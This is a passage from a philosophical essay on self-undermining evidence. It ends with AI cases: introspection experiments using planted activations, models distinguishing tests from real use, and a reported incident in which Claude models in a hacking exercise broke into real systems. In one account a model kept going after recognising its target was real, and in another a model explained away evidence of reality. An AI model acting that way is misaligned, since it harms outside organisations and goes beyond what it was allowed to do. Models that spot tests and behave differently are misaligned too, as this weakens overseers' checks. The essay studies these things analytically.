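2. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a defeater for the belief that their faculties are reliable.
3. That is also a defeater for everything they believe by using those faculties, including naturalism and evolution.
4. So nobody who sees this can rationally accept both.

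Plantinga supports step 1 by pointing out that natural selection favours useful behaviour, whatever beliefs produce it. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to pet a tiger but thinks the best way is to run away from it. Paul survives, though his belief is false. In a later book, Plantinga calculated that if each of a thousand independent beliefs is as likely to be false as true, the probability that at least three-quarters of them are true is less than 10^−58.

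That calculation treats beliefs as independent of one another, but critics deny that they are, because people use the same beliefs for many purposes. If Paul thinks that running away from things brings him closer to them, he will also run away from food when he is hungry. On theories of meaning like Ruth Millikan's, what a belief is about also depends on the function it evolved to serve, so a state that evolved to guide people away from tigers is probably about tigers. These replies are convincing for beliefs about tigers and food. They are less convincing for naturalism and other beliefs about matters like the origin of the universe, because mistakes about such matters seldom killed anyone.

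In 1998, Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober objected to step 3. Evidence that fewer than 90% of our beliefs are true, for example, needn't undermine the claim that at least half of them are, and it doesn't give us a reason to give up each belief.

Another reply is that we know more about our faculties than how they arose, because we have also seen them work. Plantinga answers that this reply relies on the faculties in question, as if someone who had taken a drug that destroys most people's ability to reason tried to reason his way to the conclusion that it hadn't affected him. His objection would be fair if naturalists already had a serious reason to doubt their faculties, since circular reasoning can't remove such a reason. But we know about the drug because we have seen what it does to people, whereas step 1 depends on disputed assumptions about belief and behaviour. If the probability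 is merely unknown, it is even less clear that anyone has a defeater.

The alternative would face the same worry. Someone who believes that God designed their faculties to be reliable has to use those faculties to reach that belief, as Arnauld pointed out to Descartes.

### Simulation arguments that start from our computers

Bostrom's simulation argument relies on evidence about technology, such as how much computing power a civilisation could build. Joe Carlsmith discusses a difficulty with this evidence in *Simulation Arguments* (2022). If we are simulated, so are the computers we have studied, and studying them may teach us little about the machine that runs our world. That machine might belong to a universe with different physics, where computing takes far more or far fewer resources.

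Part of the argument still holds. If we aren't simulated, our evidence about computing is sound, and Bostrom's reasoning applies to it. If we are, his conclusion that we may well be simulated was right, however bad our evidence for it. But we can't be confident in any particular probability that we are simulated, because a simulated person has no good basis for estimating what civilisations do outside the simulation.

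Being simulated also undermines a person's evidence less than being a Boltzmann brain would. A simulated person can have a working memory and real records of a simulated past, so they can still trust their evidence about the world inside the simulation, whereas a Boltzmann brain can't trust even its memory of having just read a sentence.

### Reject, suspend or discount

Carroll would reject a theory that undermines its own evidence, and some cosmologists use this as a working test. Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, describes space as staying the same size while all masses grow. He argues that ordinary observers greatly outnumber Boltzmann brains under this description, and takes this as a reason to prefer it. But he also says that no measurement could distinguish it from the usual description. If both describe the same universe, it is hard to see how the number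 of brains could depend on which one we use.

Dogramaci (2026), in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, raises a more general worry. He grants that we learn directly from experience that we have hands and that there is a cat in the room, but argues that we still have no principled reason to believe that the universe began with low entropy. The hypothesis that we live in a bubble of order that formed by chance, and that there were never any dinosaurs, could predict our evidence just as well. Laws that treat the past and the future differently might solve the problem, but he finds it odd to draw a conclusion about physics merely from a wish to avoid scepticism. I agree, because our inability to justifiably believe a theory is a reason not to build on it, but isn't evidence that it is false.

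Someone else might suspend judgement on everything. They can do this consistently if they also suspend judgement on the argument that led them there. Sextus Empiricus accepted this, and compared sceptical arguments to a laxative, which leaves the body along with what it clears out. But the response seems excessive for such a small problem. The evidence that led me to a strange cosmology may give me reason to doubt the cosmology long before it gives me reason to doubt that there is a chair by the door.

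The remaining option is to keep the theory but *discount* it, as Elga's method does. Using Page's numbers again, suppose that only one ordinary observer in 1,000 in a small universe would get the astronomical evidence for a large one. The probability of my experience in a small universe then drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. In a universe full of Boltzmann brains, it is still about 1 in a billion. If I began with equal credence in both, I should now think it about a thousand times more likely that the universe is small and the astronomers have been unlucky. I think this is the best of the three responses, because it lets the evidence count for something without undermining itself. It requires starting credences and a rule for deciding which observer I am, and both are in dispute.

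None of this shows that experience is valid. As Wolpert and colleagues point out, when an argument contradicts one of its own premises, we learn that something in it is wrong, but not what. Someone who kept all the other steps could equally conclude that Newton's laws are wrong.

Suppose a stranger on a train tells you that nobody on board knows what they are talking about. If he is right, you have no reason to believe him, so you ignore the remark. But you haven't learned that the other passengers are well informed, so you go back to whatever you thought of them before he spoke. Similarly, an agent that rejects the argument for Boltzmann brains for the same reason is entitled to as much trust in its experience as it was before it heard the argument, which may be none. The lifelong victim of a perfect deceiver could understand Rovelli and Wolpert's objection and be right to accept it, but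 the victim's senses would still be unreliable.

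## How an artificial agent can and cannot check its own inputs

Someone outside the deceiver's simulation could see straight away that the victim's senses are unreliable. People are normally outside the machines they build, and they can check a machine's inputs in a way the machine can't.

An engineer can check whether a robot's camera works by looking at the room herself, so her check isn't epistemically circular. The robot can't check its sensors from outside in this way, because everything it learns about the room comes through them. But the engineer can't check human senses as a whole from outside either.

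### When the engineer reports back

The engineer's report on the camera reaches the robot through a network port, so it is another input the robot would have to trust. Suppose the robot considers three possibilities. The camera and port may both be sound, only the camera may be faulty, or an intruder may control both. If the port is sound, the robot receives the engineer's verdict on the camera, which is right 95% of the time. An intruder who controlled both would always send a favourable verdict.

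| Possibility | Credence before | Probability of the report "your camera is accurate" | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera is accurate and the port is honest | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The camera is faulty and the port is honest | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| An intruder controls both | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 |

The report nearly rules out an ordinary fault, which is what the robot usually needs to know about. It also makes the presence of an intruder more credible. The engineer could attach a code that an intruder wouldn't know, but the robot would then have to trust the memory that stores the code and the processor that checks it.

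The robot can also benefit without believing her, or even hearing from her. If she finds a fault and repairs it, more of the robot's beliefs will be true from then on. An externalist would say they are also better justified, although the robot may notice no difference.

An artificial agent can at least keep track of which questions its inputs could answer. In *Epistemic Memory*, Ho, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that learns categories such as "red ball" and "blue box" in good light, then has to rely on depth or heat. It still stores the categories, but nothing it now senses depends on colour. They propose that the robot group together all the hypotheses its present sensors can't tell apart, and regroup them whenever its sensors or surroundings change. This keeps the robot from reporting colours it can't detect, provided it is right about what its sensors respond to. However,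 no change of sensors would let it distinguish a real room from a perfect simulation of one.

### What a formal system can prove about itself

Logicians have worked out how far a system that only reasons can show that it is reliable. A formal system T is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. If T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Kurt Gödel showed how to turn statements about T's proofs into statements about numbers, so T can be used to reason about what it can prove. T ⊢ P means "T proves P", and □P is the arithmetical sentence that expresses this inside T. T is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

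Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) says that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency:

> If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1).

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. It concerns the claim "if T proves P, then P is true", which is what T would need to establish in order to vouch for its own proof of P:

> If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

So T can vouch for its proofs of P only if it can already prove P. It can show, for example, that any proof it might find of Goldbach's conjecture would be trustworthy only if it can prove Goldbach's conjecture. The argument for Löb's theorem goes like this:

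1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Gödel's technique yields a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.
3. If T proves L, it also proves □L → P. It proves □L as well, because T can verify its own proofs. So it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives □L → □P.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give □L → P.
5. By step 2, that is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
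6. T can verify this proof too, so it proves □L.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves P.

General soundness means that □P → P holds for every P. If T proved all of these statements, it would prove every P, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. Gödel's theorem follows from the single case where P is 0 = 1, since "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to saying that T doesn't prove 0 = 1.

An inconsistent system, on the other hand, can prove anything, including its own consistency, because every statement follows from a contradiction. A proof by T that T is consistent would show that T is inconsistent. That makes it worse evidence of reliability than Hank's claim to be trustworthy, which an honest witness could also make.

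A stronger system can prove that T is consistent, much as the engineer can check the camera. For instance, the usual axioms of set theory prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But someone who doubts arithmetic is unlikely to be more confident about set theory.

A reasoner that deals in probabilities can do somewhat better. In *Logical Induction*, published in 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a theorem prover supplies new results. They treat the probabilities as prices for bets, and require that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. An algorithm that meets this requirement is a *logical inductor*. One of its properties is a form of self-trust, roughly:

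> Prₙ(φ | Prₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here Prₙ is the inductor's probability on day n, m is a later day, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". If the inductor estimates today how likely φ is, given that its future probability for φ is above 0.9, its estimate will be at least about 0.9. It therefore trusts its later probabilities without having proved that they will be right. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly to avoid problems with statements that refer to their own probability. For any computable limit on proof length, the inductor also becomes nearly certain that no proof within that limit derives a contradiction from its axioms, but it never becomes certain that there is no such proof of any length.

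This assurance is weaker than proof. It holds in the long run, and nobody can say when it will be good enough. It also assumes that the theorem prover's results are correct. If the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that they remain consistent when combined with the false statement that they are inconsistent. A logical inductor given the theorems of this combined system would come to believe that false statement, and would trust its future self just as much as one given only true theorems.

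All of these results concern proof and are only an analogy for perception. "The camera shows a real chair" is an empirical claim, not a theorem, and nothing in Gödel's or Löb's results prevents the robot from having good reason to believe it. The robot can't rule out a perfect deceiver because its inputs would be the same with or without one, and that would be true even if there were no incompleteness theorems.

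### Learning from feedback that may be false

Most machines that learn never try to prove anything about themselves. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one and adjusts itself to earn more. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, ask what such a program should do if some of its rewards are false and nothing marks them as false. They add a second process that watches how the program learns. It measures how much the program's behaviour shifts from one update to the next, how consistently it prefers the same action and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. From these it estimates a level of trust, w, between 0 and 1, for each experience. The program then learns less from experiences it trusts less:

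> new settings = old settings − learning rate × w × usual correction

In the main test, a simulated animal learned to run while the researchers replaced 30% of its rewards with random numbers during part of the training. Over five training runs, the average score was 854 with the trust estimate and 805 without it. The standard deviations between runs were 103 and 137, so a gain of about 50 could easily be due to chance. The trust estimate raised the worst run's score more, from 383 to 634. When the researchers falsified rewards only in certain situations, it raised the average from 1,054 to 1,914, a much stronger result, though it comes from the same simulated animal.

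Zhang and colleagues also report that trust fell when they falsified rewards and recovered afterwards, but stayed fairly high when they added noise that averaged out to zero. In another test they reversed every reward for the first 30% of training, and trust fell again. The program can't have detected that these rewards were false. If a second program's designers wanted the opposite behaviour and rewarded it honestly, it would receive the same numbers during that phase, so its trust estimate would fall too.

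In a separate experiment, researchers trained a network to sort items into ten classes labelled with digits. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, they labelled every 3 as "8" and every 5 as "6". The network's accuracy later recovered to about 98%, but its uncertainty, which had dropped while the labels were false, stayed low. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its beliefs remained distorted even though its answers were right. That seems too strong, because a network trained only on correct labels would also become more certain as it learned. They also report that uncertainty distinguishes the steps with false labels from the later ones with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But uncertainty usually falls during training, so it would help to tell early steps from late ones even if every label had been correct.

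The paper doesn't claim that its method would work against a deceiver who adapts to the learner, since the learner's internal signals might then contain no usable information about which rewards are false.

### A guess that comes back as an observation

Programmers can give a language model tools, such as a database search, and add the results to the text it works from. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that this can make a guess look like evidence. Suppose a medical agent queries an "expert tool" about a patient's symptoms, and the tool, which is also a language model, returns a guess of pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The system records this as a tool result, just as it would record a thermometer reading, and the agent then treats pneumonia as an observation.

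They argue that circular justification is inevitable in any system that satisfies three assumptions:

- The system treats the agent's own statements and the results of its tools as the same kind of thing.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool does.
- Statements from a language model can influence whether the system asserts a claim, qualifies it or declines to make it.

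In the proof, the agent makes a claim and passes it to a tool that consults a second model. The tool returns the second model's opinion as an observation, which the system uses to decide how firmly to hold the claim. This adds no new fact about the world, and a better second model wouldn't change that. The argument is only about design, and Romanchuk and Bondar don't measure how often real systems go wrong in this way.

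"Inevitable" is too strong, because the circle appears only when the agent consults a tool of this kind. The comparison with Roxanne's bootstrapping is also imperfect, because she checked her gauge only against its own readings, whereas a second model may contain information that the first lacks. If the second model is right more often than chance and its errors are independent of the first's, its agreement is evidence. However, two models trained on much the same text may share many errors, and two copies of one model will share more.

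Romanchuk and Bondar propose labeling each tool according to whether it observes the world, calculates from observations or generates statements, and never counting generated statements as observations. This would help the system keep track of where a claim came from. But somebody has to apply the labels correctly. Their scheme classes a database as a tool that observes the world, but the database may be full of text that a language model wrote, and the agent can't discover this from the label.

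### Planting a thought

An agent might at least know its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a way to test this. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. To find a pattern that stands for bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations as it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

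A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a planted thought, named it correctly, and did both before otherwise using the word for it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time with the pattern planted in the most favourable layer at the most favourable strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted thought. Planting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more inclined to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

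If a model detects only 20% of planted thoughts, the lack of a report is weak evidence that nothing was planted. When researchers plant a thought in half of all trials and the model reports nothing, the probability that they planted one falls only from 0.50 to 0.44. A report of a planted thought is much stronger evidence in the experiment, but it might not be in ordinary use. A model could produce no false alarms in a hundred trials and still have a true false-alarm rate of 1%. If only one conversation in a thousand involved tampering, that model would be right about 2% of the time when it reported tampering.

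Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that even a genuine internal check can give the wrong answer. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when he also planted the pattern for bread in its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The check seems to use the model's earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered.

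Later researchers repeated the main experiment on models whose activations anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used two of the largest. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, planted the concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, removed it before asking and measured the probability that the model would answer yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes what happened when researchers disabled a model's learned tendency to refuse requests, which they suspected of also making it deny having thoughts. *Steering Awareness* (2025) covers models with special training for the task. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, used models that take pictures as well as text. Their main results are:

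| Study and model | Condition | Notices | Notices and names it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | Best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Best layer for each measure | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B | Ordinary version | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Same model | Refusal disabled | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
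| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Plain question | 0.3% | – | 0.2% |
| Same model | Question with an explanation of how a model could introspect | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |
| *Steering Awareness*, Qwen 2.5 32B | No special training | 7.9% | – | – |
| Same model | Trained for the task, tested on new concepts | 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Blank grey image | 44.7% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
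| Same model | Image of an unrelated object | 15.3% | 2.7% | – |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies planted concepts in different ways and at different strengths. But the same model can go from almost never noticing to noticing quite often when only the wording of the question changes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a strong signal of the planted concept in the later layers that faded just before the model answered. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no information about the tampering.

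Training also affects how often a model raises false alarms. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma without the later stages of training claimed to notice something in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was anything to notice.

### Something odd, but what?

Models detect planted thoughts much more often than they can identify them. When Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" about three-quarters of the time. They conclude that the model detects a disturbance and then guesses its content. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the research as a whole. The detection is not always reliable either. At one setting where Qwen often detected planted thoughts, it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow,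 though both rates were lower than its detection rate.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is introspection. In the original experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "my present state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that detected only unusualness would get the same score. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four models often reported these concepts as planted thoughts, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) answers that detecting something unusual may be the first stage of introspection, not an alternative to it. In that study, models had to report the position where the researchers had intervened, which requires more than a general sense that something is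 wrong.

For an agent checking its inputs, being able to tell altered activations from an odd prompt matters more than whether that ability is called "introspection". If an alarm responds to both, the agent has reason to be careful but can't tell whether to distrust the text or itself. Similarly, when the robot's camera and bumper disagreed, it couldn't tell which one to distrust.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish seeing from thinking. Of their six models, only Gemma reliably identified planted thoughts, and even it often mistook them for part of the image. When shown a blank image, Gemma never reported seeing a concept planted at low strength, but it did in 51% of trials at four times that strength. When the researchers planted a concept in the activations that represent the picture, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. It also mistook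 images for planted thoughts. With a differently worded prompt and nothing planted, it reported a planted thought for 93% of the images. When shown an apple, for example, it reported the thought "temptation".

Even a model that made none of these mistakes would know only about its own states. Someone could feed it false text or images without tampering with its activations, so it would have no planted thought to find.

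### Telling a test from real use

Developers routinely test models by putting them in invented situations to see how they behave. A model in such a test is in a small simulation, and researchers have measured how well models can tell when they are being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), twelve models read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. The leading commercial models did well above chance, and the four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. Models sometimes disagreed about transcripts that combined a realistic task with signs of a test. On one set of work tasks, GPT-5.4 more often went by the realistic task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated the signs of a test as decisive. However, judging someone else's transcript is easier in one respect than working out one's own situation halfway through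 a conversation, because the whole record is available.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic that come closer to the agent's own view. Anthropic found signs in a model's activations that it had recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Programming problems differ from ordinary conversations in many ways besides being tests, so a fairer comparison would use real programming requests. Models state such suspicions less often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one test of its conduct.

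A model can recognise many tests because the people who write them carelessly include details that real users wouldn't produce. This also weakens the engineer's check on the model. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to behave less covertly and found that the training also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test. The engineer can see exactly what the model did in a test, but has to assume that it would do the same elsewhere.

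### Real systems taken for simulated ones

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes cases of the opposite mistake. Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems as an exercise. They were told that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

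By Anthropic's account, the models did mostly take real systems for part of the exercise, but they differed once there were signs that the systems were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, and decided that it wasn't.
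- An unreleased research model worked out that a system it had entered had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the system was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 noted early on that what it was about to do would be wrong on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections. It also took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged them. A language model learns from text written before its training ended, so the correct date can look wrong to it. When outside systems reacted to what it had done, it assumed the reactions were scripted. By then it could explain almost any evidence of reality as part of a simulation, so further evidence no longer counted against the simulation hypothesis. The hypothesis of a perfect deceiver has the same problem.

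The models had reason to start from that hypothesis. It was in their instructions, and Anthropic points out that such exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one. But the instructions were only an input, and in this case the people outside were sincerely mistaken. The models couldn't inspect the network from outside, as the engineers could have.

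Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents that weren't designed as a comparison. The evidence about what the models believed also comes from their written reasoning, and the experiments with planted thoughts are some reason to be cautious about models' reports about themselves. A false belief about reality isn't the whole explanation, since Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

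An agent in this position can decide what to do without settling whether it is in a simulation. Suppose continuing gains 1 point if the target is simulated and loses 100 if it is real, while stopping scores 0. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than about 99% confident (100/101) that the target is simulated. An unfamiliar security certificate and a surprising date are weak grounds for that much confidence, and Mythos 5 had already recognised how serious the action would be if the target was real. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal whatever it believed about its surroundings.
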